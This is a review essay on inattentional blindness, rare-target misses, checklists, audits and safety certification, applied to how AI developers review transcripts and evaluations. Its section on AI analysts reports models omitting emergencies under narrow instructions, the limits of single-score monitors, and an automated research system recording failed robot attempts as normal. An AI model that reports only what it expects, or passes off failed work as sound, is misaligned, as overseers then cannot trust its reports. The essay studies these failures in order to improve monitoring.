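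Experts also miss unexpected objects when they are looking for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* adds that all the radiologists saw the gorilla when the experimenters showed them the image again. None of the untrained volunteers had noticed it during the task, so training seems to have helped a little.

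This failure occurs at the third of the five steps between an anomaly and a decision. The scan recorded the gorilla and the radiologists looked at it, but most didn't recognize that anything was odd. Requiring someone to open every transcript would not prevent the same mistake in transcript review.

A radiologist could be excused for missing a gorilla, which has no medical meaning. Real findings get missed too, but the reason is harder to establish. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most don't clearly show that inattentional blindness was the cause. A proper test needs an object that participants have no reason to expect, and a main task that they can complete without noticing it. If participants suspect that something extra might appear, they set aside some attention for it, and the test no longer measures inattentional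 blindness.

A general expectation of surprise may not protect staff at an AI developer much. They know that models surprise people, which sets them apart from first-time viewers of the gorilla video. But in 2010 Simons made a sequel for viewers who knew about the gorilla, and he writes in *But did you see the gorilla* that they watched so hard for it that they missed other unexpected events. An evaluation team that has just had one embarrassing surprise may likewise watch so hard for a repeat that it misses other surprises.

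A company also can't easily solve this problem by hiring people who are better at noticing the unexpected. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which standard measures of cognitive ability barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object. Experience helps in some studies. In a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on a car's dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* states in its subtitle that "expertise can increase inattentional blindness". Hults and colleagues suggest adding a further review by people with different expectations or goals.

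### Rare faults

People also miss things they *are* looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, studied this problem in the laboratory in 2005 because airport screeners and radiologists face it every day. Breast cancer screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

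One explanation would be that rarity makes people worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Another is that they demand more evidence before they say that a target is there. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before saying yes. In the simplest version,

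P(yes | target) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(yes | no target) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by a large amount (1.8 standard deviations on average), while sensitivity hardly changed.

For example, suppose a reader with a d′ of 2.5 has 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a fault. With a neutral criterion (c = 0), she catches 89% of the faults and wrongly flags 11% of the sound transcripts, which means about 18 faults found, 2 missed and 103 false alarms. If she raises her criterion to 0.9, she catches 64% of the faults and wrongly flags 1.6% of the sound transcripts, which means about 13 faults found, 7 missed and 15 false alarms. Her total errors fall from about 105 to 23, so her manager will probably trust her more. Whether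 she is a better safeguard depends on how much worse a missed fault is than time wasted on a false alarm.

Months of clean results from routine review could push reviewers toward the stricter criterion. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. People who review transcripts rarely learn what they missed, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Unpublished weak results may also have inflated the figures. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a common sign of this problem, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with usable data. The evidence seems to establish the direction of the shift but not its size.

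Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting occasional bursts of trials with many targets and feedback into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. Its success is part of the case for planting known faults in real work, though it also produced more false alarms. Rewards may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately under an unequal reward scheme than an equal one.

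The cause of missed rare targets isn't fully settled either. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If they are right, telling reviewers to lower their threshold will help less than giving them shorter shifts.

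In all these experiments the searcher knows what the target looks like, so the results apply most directly to faults already on an evaluator's list. An anomaly is rare and also hasn't been described in advance, which should make it harder to find, but these studies don't measure how much harder.

### The gorilla in the dataset

Evaluation staff spend more time analyzing results than watching for things to cross a screen. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, adapted the gorilla experiment to data analysis. They invented a dataset of the body mass index and one-day step count of 1,786 people, which showed a waving gorilla when one variable was plotted against the other. One group of students was asked to consider three hypotheses and to report what else they could conclude. The hypotheses were that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that more steps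 went with a lower body mass index among women, and that more steps went with a higher one among men. The other group was given no hypotheses and was asked only what they concluded from the data.

Fourteen of the 19 students with hypotheses missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without. Yanai and Lercher describe the second group as "almost five times more likely" to discover it, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.8). The gorilla was found by 26% of the students with hypotheses and 64% of those without, so the open question made students about two and a half times as likely to find it.

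They report a P value of 0.034 from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided if the instructions made no difference. This matches the one-sided form of the test; the two-sided form, which also counts splits at least as unlikely in the other direction, gives about 0.04. With only 33 students, the result is sensitive to small changes. If one more student with hypotheses had found the gorilla, the one-sided value would have been 0.065.

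The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalyzed the experiment in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. If having a hypothesis can only make people miss more, the data favor an effect by 5.88 to 1, so a reader who began at even odds should end up about 86% confident that the effect exists. If the effect could go either way, the ratio drops to 3 to 1, which counts as "not worth more than a bare mention" on a standard scale. Wagenmakers and Gronau find the idea plausible and would like the experiment repeated with more people.

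The two groups' instructions also differed in more than the hypotheses. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025) reproduces them. The open group's instructions included "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?", while the hypothesis group was told to choose a test and calculate P values. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap was due to the hypotheses and how much to the open group's explicit invitation to look around. The post gives the group sizes as 119 and 45. If the published comparison drew on those students, it includes 16% of the larger group and 31% of the smaller, and students who finish an exercise that seems optional may not be typical.

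Still, the experiment points to a different failure from the radiologists'. Students could test the three hypotheses without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that those given the hypotheses very often didn't plot it. These students never looked at the gorilla, so they missed it at the second of the five steps. More process could have prevented this, since a rule requiring every analyst to plot the raw data before testing anything would have put the gorilla in front of all 33 students. Such a rule would not have helped the radiologists, who already had a gorilla in front of them.

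Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the idea of looking without a hypothesis. They argue that every observer has some expectation of what might be interesting, and that the choice of tool already reflects one, much as a fishing net is made for a certain kind of fish. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 because they had used theory to decide what instrument to build. Felin and colleagues also object to the gorilla experiment. People always leave an indefinite number of things unnoticed, they argue, and a meteorologist who fails to remark on a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing of scientific interest. They compare an experimenter who hides something and then distracts people to a magician.

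In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover any thought at all. They meant an idea that someone sets out to test, not background knowledge, which they had already said people need in order to recognize a surprise. They gave the example of a heart current that electrophysiologists named "funny" because it behaved unexpectedly. The distraction was deliberate, they said, because they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract. The gorilla was only a way to tell whether a student had plotted the data.

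One of the critics, Denis Noble, had worked on that current. In a second response, *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argued that the current looked funny only to someone who had a particular model of heart rhythm in mind. They also argued that people blinded by a hypothesis need a better one.

Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Both sides think that people need to know well what is normal before they can notice anything odd, as Kuhn also argued. Neither side offers evidence that people assigned a narrow question still notice everything else. An AI developer therefore probably won't achieve much by telling an inexperienced employee to "just look at" some transcripts. The critics are also right that a gorilla is unusually easy to recognize. A transcript may contain dozens of slightly strange passages, and the reader has to decide which of them mean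 something, so open-ended looking is probably harder than the experiment makes it seem.

### AI models as the analysts

No replication with human analysts is known. Several people have tried similar problems on AI models. These tests matter in themselves because models now do much of the transcript reading at AI companies.

chi-raag gave the gorilla dataset to two models of the time, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the open instructions only. Both reported averages and made a scatter plot, and neither mentioned anything strange in it. When chi-raag uploaded the plot as an image and asked again, both noticed an odd pattern, which Claude called artificial and ChatGPT called artistic, but neither saw a gorilla. With no hypothesis group to compare against, this says nothing about whether hypotheses distract models. It does show that a model can produce the revealing picture without examining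 it.

Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered well-known datasets. In one, they reversed the horsepower figures for a set of cars, so that the plot showed fuel efficiency rising with power. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described it as falling, as it does in the real data. The models did better with invented datasets whose labels only suggested a pattern, but Couch and Altman still compared their chance of spotting an oddity to a coin toss. Changing the instructions made little difference. These results complicate the argument that written expectations help people notice anomalies. Such expectations help an observer who checks the data against them, but the models seem to have reported what they expected instead of what the plots showed.

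The most careful of these studies is Shin's *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). Shin wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. Shin gave four models every description under three different instructions. The table shows the share of descriptions for which each model mentioned the emergency.

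| Model | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | Report only the nodule | Report all significant findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The middle column is the least interesting, because a model that keeps quiet when told to has followed its instructions. Omissions in the first column are more serious, because a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning a collapsed lung, and a doctor could not justify leaving it out. The two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up about nine times in ten, so they would have scored highly on a test of the assigned task alone.

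Stronger models didn't reliably do better. On a smaller set of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under either narrow instruction, though only 9 usable pairs of answers remained for the work-up and 21 for the stricter wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the instructions forbade any such remark and said it would count as a failure. The difference seems to come from how each company trained its models, so a developer has to test the specific model it uses as a monitor rather than rely on results for another family or an earlier version.

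Shin argues that the comparison with human inattentional blindness holds because the people watching the basketball game were also following an instruction, but the analogy is looser than that. Viewers who missed the gorilla said, when asked directly, that they hadn't seen it. Shin's experiment showed that a model could report the emergency under an open instruction, but it didn't show that the model failed to detect the emergency under a narrow one. The model may have failed only at the fourth step, reporting, which a change of wording could fix. Either way, a person relying on the report wouldn't learn of the emergency from it.

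The breadth of the requested output appears to affect whether models mention an unexpected finding. When Shin asked the models a single question about the nodule, mentions of the emergency fell from 100% to almost none, and the answers were very short. With three questions, Haiku recovered to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. This raises a concern about automated monitoring, because a monitor that returns one score for one named fault has about the narrowest output possible.

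A second model fixed the problem in this setting. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each narrow report from GPT-4o mini, along with the original description, and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had left out. It restored all 24. It also raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions with no emergency, a rate that would matter more in practice than in a small test. If 20 of every 1,000 cases contained a real emergency, the second model would flag those 20 and about 122 others, so roughly one flag in seven would be real. The emergencies were also ones that any medical textbook describes. The study doesn't address the much harder question of whether a second reader would recognize a kind of model behavior that no textbook describes. Shin worked alone, built the cases from templates and used other AI models to judge the answers.

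AI systems that carry out research have similar trouble over longer tasks. *InquiTree* (2026) describes a test environment that occasionally gave research agents plausible but false experimental results, to see whether they would immediately redo the study. For comparison, the researchers showed the models the same results in isolation and asked whether they were valid. They concluded that richer context may make tunnel vision worse, because it encourages an agent to keep its account coherent. *Agon* (2026), an account of an automated research system by its builders, includes a robotics experiment in which the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as completing normally. Videos from other robotics runs showed grippers closing on empty air, and the system accepted them as valid evidence. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such failures happen,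 but it closely resembles the invented case of the six deleted files.

### Inspecting and testing software

Software engineers have run experiments on finding faults that are much closer to an evaluation suite. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili (1995) assigned 48 graduate students to teams of three and had each team inspect two documents specifying what a program should do. Some students worked ad hoc, with only their own judgment to guide them. Others had a checklist of questions covering many kinds of fault. The rest used scenarios, which were step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions, and each member of a team had a different one.

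Students with scenarios found more faults than either of the other groups, and the checklist users did no better than the students working ad hoc. Directing students' attention improved their detection of the faults their scenarios were designed to find. The researchers counted the other faults separately, and on those the scenario users did not do measurably worse than the other groups.

This is the best experimental evidence against the view that a specific assignment makes people less likely to notice anything else, but it isn't conclusive. Porter and Votta found a similar pattern among professional developers in 1998, but Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio independently repeated the experiment in Italy in 1997 and found no advantage for scenarios. Finding no loss in a small sample is also weak evidence, because a small experiment can miss a moderate drop in how many unassigned faults people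 detect.

The result seems to contradict the gorilla experiments. One difference is that Porter's "other" faults were still faults in a specification, which any inspector would have accepted as part of the job, whereas people searching for lung nodules aren't looking for gorillas. If that explains the results, required tests should interfere little with finding anomalies that staff would recognize as defects, and more with finding behavior that doesn't look like a defect. No experiment has directly varied whether the unexpected item looks like a defect.

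Two later experiments compared scripted testing, which follows test cases written in advance, with exploratory testing, in which the tester decides what to try next based on what just happened. In *Defect Detection Efficiency* (2007), Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius had 79 software engineering students test a text editor that contained both real and planted defects. Each student did one 90-minute session of each kind. Students found about the same number of defects with both methods, and the defects did not differ significantly in how serious or how hard to find they were. Scripted testing led to more false reports. Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment with 51 students in 2014 and got the same results.

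Wasif Afzal and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*. In four experiments with 24 professionals and 46 students, again in 90-minute sessions, participants found significantly more defects with exploratory testing than with scripted testing, including more at each level of difficulty and severity. The number of false reports didn't differ.

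The most likely reason for the conflict is the time spent writing the scripts. Itkonen's students prepared their test cases before the 90-minute session, while Afzal's testers had to write theirs during the session, which left less time for testing. If so, the experiments agree fairly well: following a script didn't make testers less likely to notice defects, but writing it took time they would otherwise have spent finding them. This displacement fits the suspicion that documents burden an AI developer's staff more than the number of tests does.

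Testers in these experiments ran the scripts by hand, which probably made scripted tests look better at revealing unexpected behavior than automated ones would be. A person following a script can still see a menu flicker or a file vanish, whereas an evaluation suite runs thousands of tasks with nobody watching and returns a score. Measuring the effect of this difference would require comparing testers who can see the running program with testers who get only a table of passes and failures. None of these studies included a group that got only the table.

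### Checklists and reports in radiology

In radiology, the equivalent of an anomaly is an incidental finding, which is something possibly important that was not the reason for the scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists are trained to look for such findings and may have search routines for them, so they seldom find one by luck. Radiology has therefore made part of its open-ended search into a procedure.

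The phrasing of a request still has a large effect. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients known to have a particular kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients during routine readings. Two radiologists told to look for the lesions found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye after being asked to rule out a melanoma. The brain scan results show that a list helps people find the faults it names. The ophthalmologists' results suggest that it may also make them miss other faults, although the study had no comparison group that was asked an open question.

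Structured reports make radiologists fill in set headings, partly to remind them to check each part of the image. Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, tested structured reporting software on trainee radiologists reading brain scans for suspected stroke. The trainees' reports became less accurate and less complete than those of colleagues who kept dictating freely. This is weak evidence about templates in general, because the study covered one piece of software in one hospital, and the main problem may have been that the form was unfamiliar. The study also scored each report as a whole, without separating what the template asked about from what it left out, so it doesn't show whether a template narrows what readers look for or only slows their writing.

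Radiologists also tend to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. An evaluation team could make the same mistake if it finds a listed fault in a new model, writes it up and stops looking.

### From one sitting to months of teamwork

Each of these experiments fixes how long people spend on the task. That makes the comparison fair, but it means the experiments can't show how a company's staff would use an hour that a requirement frees up, and displacement depends on that choice.

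Experience with a task can also make people more likely to notice unexpected events. In Neisser's umbrella experiment, 6 of 28 first-time viewers (21%) saw the woman, compared with 48% of people who had two practice rounds first. Staff who have run the same suite on ten models know what an ordinary result looks like and may have attention to spare for unusual ones. But they may also have seen so many clean results that they no longer expect anything else, as the work on rare targets would predict. A single session can't show which effect is stronger over a year, and a true test of inattentional blindness works only once per person, because afterward people watch for something unexpected.

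Researchers have tested the effects of reassurance less than those of inattention. Nobody in these studies examined a system knowing that it had already passed 20 checks. Shin cites a closely related experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice, whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or from a colleague. This shows how strongly a prior verdict sways people, but the experiment had no group without advice, so it doesn't separate the harm done by bad advice from the benefit of good advice. Experiments on how managers judge near misses, which grew out of the space shuttle accidents, test reassurance more directly.

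Working in a group changes the arithmetic of noticing. Only 4 of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla, or one in six. If ten radiologists had read the scan independently, the chance that at least one of them would have seen it is

1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 84%

An organization can notice things that most of its members miss if they look independently. Ten people with the same instructions will tend to miss the same things, which would make the real figure lower. Adding readers with different instructions helps more than adding readers with the same ones, which was also the principle behind Porter's scenarios.

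The 84% also assumes that the one person who saw the gorilla would tell the others. In most of these experiments, the researchers ask participants what they noticed. Simons and Chabris asked each viewer up to four questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. Nobody else at an AI company can ask such a specific question about a behavior that only one engineer has seen. Porter, Votta and Basili had teams meet to pool the faults that members had found individually. The meetings turned up some new faults, but members also failed to mention about as many that they had already found.

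## Field studies of checklists, audits and certified safety systems

Hospitals, factories and regulators adopted formal process long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured what happened over the following months or years. The results reflect how people chose to spend their time, which the laboratory experiments left out. But organizations often decide for themselves whether to adopt a checklist or seek a certificate, and the careful ones may do so more often. If so, some of the difference between adopters and others comes from this selection, and only the rest is an effect of the process. The researchers mostly counted deaths, injuries or pollution, and none counted how many anomalies people noticed.

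### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items check for known faults, such as an incomplete sponge count. Others are open questions, which let the team raise problems that aren't on the list. The surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, the anesthesia staff raise any concerns specific to the patient, and at the end the team discusses any trouble with the equipment.

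*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison after Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

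| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Setting | Pilot program with a local leader at each site | Province-wide adoption with public reporting |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Start of the "after" count | First week of use | Three months after introduction |
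| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Both declines in the eight hospitals were too large to attribute to chance. The study had no comparison group, so something else could have caused them, but it took less than a year and the mix of patients hardly changed. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. The results were about the same whether or not an observer was in the operating room, which is some evidence against that explanation.

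Much of the gain came from a known remedy for a known danger, and did not require anyone to notice anything unexpected. Surgical wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4% of patients, a large part of the overall drop in complications, while the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. At one hospital, infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6% as correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%.

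Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, the only statistically significant fall among the four hospitals in high-income countries. Yet its teams completed all six of the safety steps tracked by Haynes and colleagues for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, so the checklist's open questions may have helped by getting people to voice their concerns. The fall could also be due to chance or to staff knowing they were being studied. The researchers could not measure how well teams carried out the briefings, so the study offers the least evidence about the part of the checklist closest to open-ended looking.

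The Ontario study found no significant benefit, but that doesn't show the checklist had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the measured difference was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The study rules out a reduction close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, at least for the checklist as Ontario used it. The two studies' results on deaths also conflict less than the headline figures suggest. In Haynes's four high-income hospitals, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance. The results differ more on complications, which Haynes's trained data collectors tracked patient by patient and Urbach and colleagues took from administrative records.

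The Ontario figures also limit how much harm the checklist could have done by narrowing attention. The count of complications included those caused by problems that weren't on the list, so it should have risen if staff had become much worse at catching such problems. The confidence interval makes a net increase of more than about 3% in the odds of a complication unlikely. However, deep vein clots rose from 0.03% to 0.07% of procedures, and the odds of a complication after day surgery more than doubled. Chance alone probably doesn't explain these increases, but a change in how hospitals coded their records could. And if teams barely used the checklist, it had little opportunity to narrow their attention, so the lack of a large net increase would be weak evidence that using one is harmless.

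### Ticked or done

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted that compliance was really so high (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Urbach's team acknowledged that this might explain their results, but thought the checklist might also be less effective than earlier studies had suggested.

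Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared medical records with video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% on the video. The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, where one nurse ticked off all the items. The check before the first cut typically took about 42 seconds. The team skipped the final check in nine operations, although the records showed it missing in only about three.

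These percentages allow a rough estimate of how strongly a tick indicates that an item was done. Of every 100 items, staff did 47 and ticked 89. Even if they ticked every item they did, they must also have ticked 42 of the 53 they didn't do, or 79%. A tick was therefore at most 1/0.79, or about 1.3, times as likely for a completed item as for a skipped one. It raises the chance that an item was done from 47% to no more than 53%.

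Møller and colleagues counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent equipment check did not count. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, and they may have been more careful than usual. The gap also appeared outside Copenhagen. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten hospitals in a state where hospitals had described checklists as standard practice. Based on 854 observations, the researchers judged compliance suboptimal.

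Poor use of the checklist can explain the Ontario result only if proper use works. Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch study that compared deaths before and after the checklist was introduced. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed the whole list and rose by 57% for those whose teams didn't use it at all. These figures suggest that proper use works, but Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from not using the checklist. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery has less time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

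They also pointed out that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomized trial. A year later, Haugen and colleagues (2015) published one in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the specialties still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

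The checklist therefore probably does reduce complications when teams take it up seriously, but requiring teams to report its use doesn't ensure that they will. The Copenhagen operating room would have scored well on an outside check that relied on completed forms. It matters whether staff really followed a procedure, because its defenders can blame a bad result on staff who didn't. An AI developer could check its own reviews by comparing release forms with access logs. If a form lists 200 transcripts as examined, the logs should record how many the reviewers opened and for how long.

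### Random inspections

Random selection makes it easier to separate the effect of inspections from existing differences between inspected and uninspected workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

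Underreporting of small injuries, a risk with any injury count, is unlikely to explain the drop here. If injuries fell by 9% and total costs by 26%, the average cost per injury fell by about 19%. If workers had only stopped reporting minor injuries, that average would have risen.

The same researchers later studied a federal inspection program. The government chose workplaces for it with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a drop of about 9%. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. A developer that can read only a small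 share of its transcripts must also choose which ones to read, but it has no past injury counts to help it predict which are likely to contain a new kind of problem.

These trials tested visits by outside inspectors who could impose fines, rather than a company's own paperwork. The inspectors may have noticed hazards that staff had grown used to, or managers may have fixed known problems to avoid a penalty. The injury figures don't show which happened. Only inspectors noticing what staff had missed would help much with an anomaly that nobody at the company had recognized.

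### Who pays the auditor

An auditor may notice a problem and leave it out of the report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

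Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For one major pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

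Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on hiring better auditors. Auditors who repeatedly write down figures just under the limit know where the limit is, so inattention doesn't explain the errors in the old reports. Of the five steps, the failure was mostly in reporting, and more training in how to recognize pollution would have helped little.

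Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so their main comparison can't show how much each change contributed. It does suggest three questions about outside assessors of AI models: who chooses them, who can end their contract, and whether anybody repeats a sample of their work. An assessor with a strong reputation to protect may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, even if the developer pays for the assessment.

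### What audits pick up

Honest auditors can still look at the wrong things. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 reports on major accidents for descriptions of what an audit could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure. In some cases, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was or concentrated on paperwork instead of operations. In others, a known problem got worse without a timely response. They also describe audits "failing silently", when auditors missed a threat while praising the organization's performance.

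All 44 reports concern accidents, so audits that prevented an accident are missing from the sample. Unlike the auditors, the investigators also knew which hazard had turned out to matter. The analysis can therefore identify ways audits fail but not how often they fail.

*Audit masquerade*, a companion study by Hutchinson and colleagues, examines 327 corrective actions that followed ordinary audits, so it does not depend on accidents. Hutchinson discussed it on The Safety of Work, a podcast hosted by Provan and Rae, whose show notes list a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements. Asked whether audits improve the safety of work, he answered, "Possibly, but it depends." Corrective actions don't fully show what auditors looked at, since an auditor who inspects a machine and finds it sound requests no action. Still, managers will mostly change documents if that is mostly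 what auditors ask for. In the same episode, Provan said that unless something stands out, "it can be hard to be curious and to notice these weak signals."

Some auditors notice weak signals but, because of the format or habits of reporting, leave them out of their written reports. Gelderen et al. (2017) studied internal audits in hospitals, in which colleagues from several professions interview staff and visit wards. Hospital boards considered the audits effective and said the interviews and visits could reveal "soft signals", such as an unsafe culture or poor communication. But they complained that the written reports omitted these signals.

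An AI developer's report could omit a tester's vague doubt about a new model in the same way, if the form has boxes only for dangers that the framework names. Adding a box for unconfirmed doubts would take little effort, but the people deciding on the release would still have to read what testers wrote there.

### Certified safety systems

Companies can also pay an outside body to certify their whole system for managing safety. OHSAS 18001, for years the main international standard for workplace safety, required certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. A company could therefore meet the standard and still be dangerous, which makes it a good test of whether formal structure is related to how people actually work.

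In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched records from large certification companies with government data on injuries at American workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

In an invented example, certified plants had 7.5 injuries per 1,000 workers a year before they joined and 6 afterward, while the rate at other plants stayed at 10. Certification then accounts for the drop from 7.5 to 6, a 20% reduction. The rest of the 40% gap between certified and other plants existed before certification. Someone choosing a supplier can use the whole gap, because it doesn't matter to them why a plant is safer, but a manager deciding whether to adopt the standard should expect only the 20% reduction.

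Even that estimate is reliable only if the certified plants would, without certification, have followed the same course as similar plants. But a new manager who cares about safety might both seek the certificate and fix the machines. The government's injury data also come from employers' own logs, so pressure to look good could lower the recorded count.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 American manufacturing firms and also found better safety after certification. The gains were larger in firms with complex operations and tight coupling, where a fault in one part quickly affects the next. That is encouraging for AI developers, whose systems are complex. But sales growth and profitability also improved. A safety system might improve these too, for example by reducing stoppages, but firms that are already improving could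 also be more likely to seek certification.

These results count against a strong version of Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which certification would be only for show. They are weaker evidence about noticing unexpected problems, because a factory can reduce injuries by dealing with familiar hazards, such as by guarding saws and maintaining forklifts. It's also unclear whether a good result would be more recorded anomalies or fewer, since more alert staff should record more of them, as research on error reporting in hospitals has found.

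### Process management and exploration

The closest field measure of displacement comes from a study of patents. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman followed photography and paint companies over 20 years. They measured process management by the number of certificates a company held under ISO 9000, a family of quality standards that requires a company to document its procedures and follow them. They expected process management to favor work whose results are quick and easy to measure.

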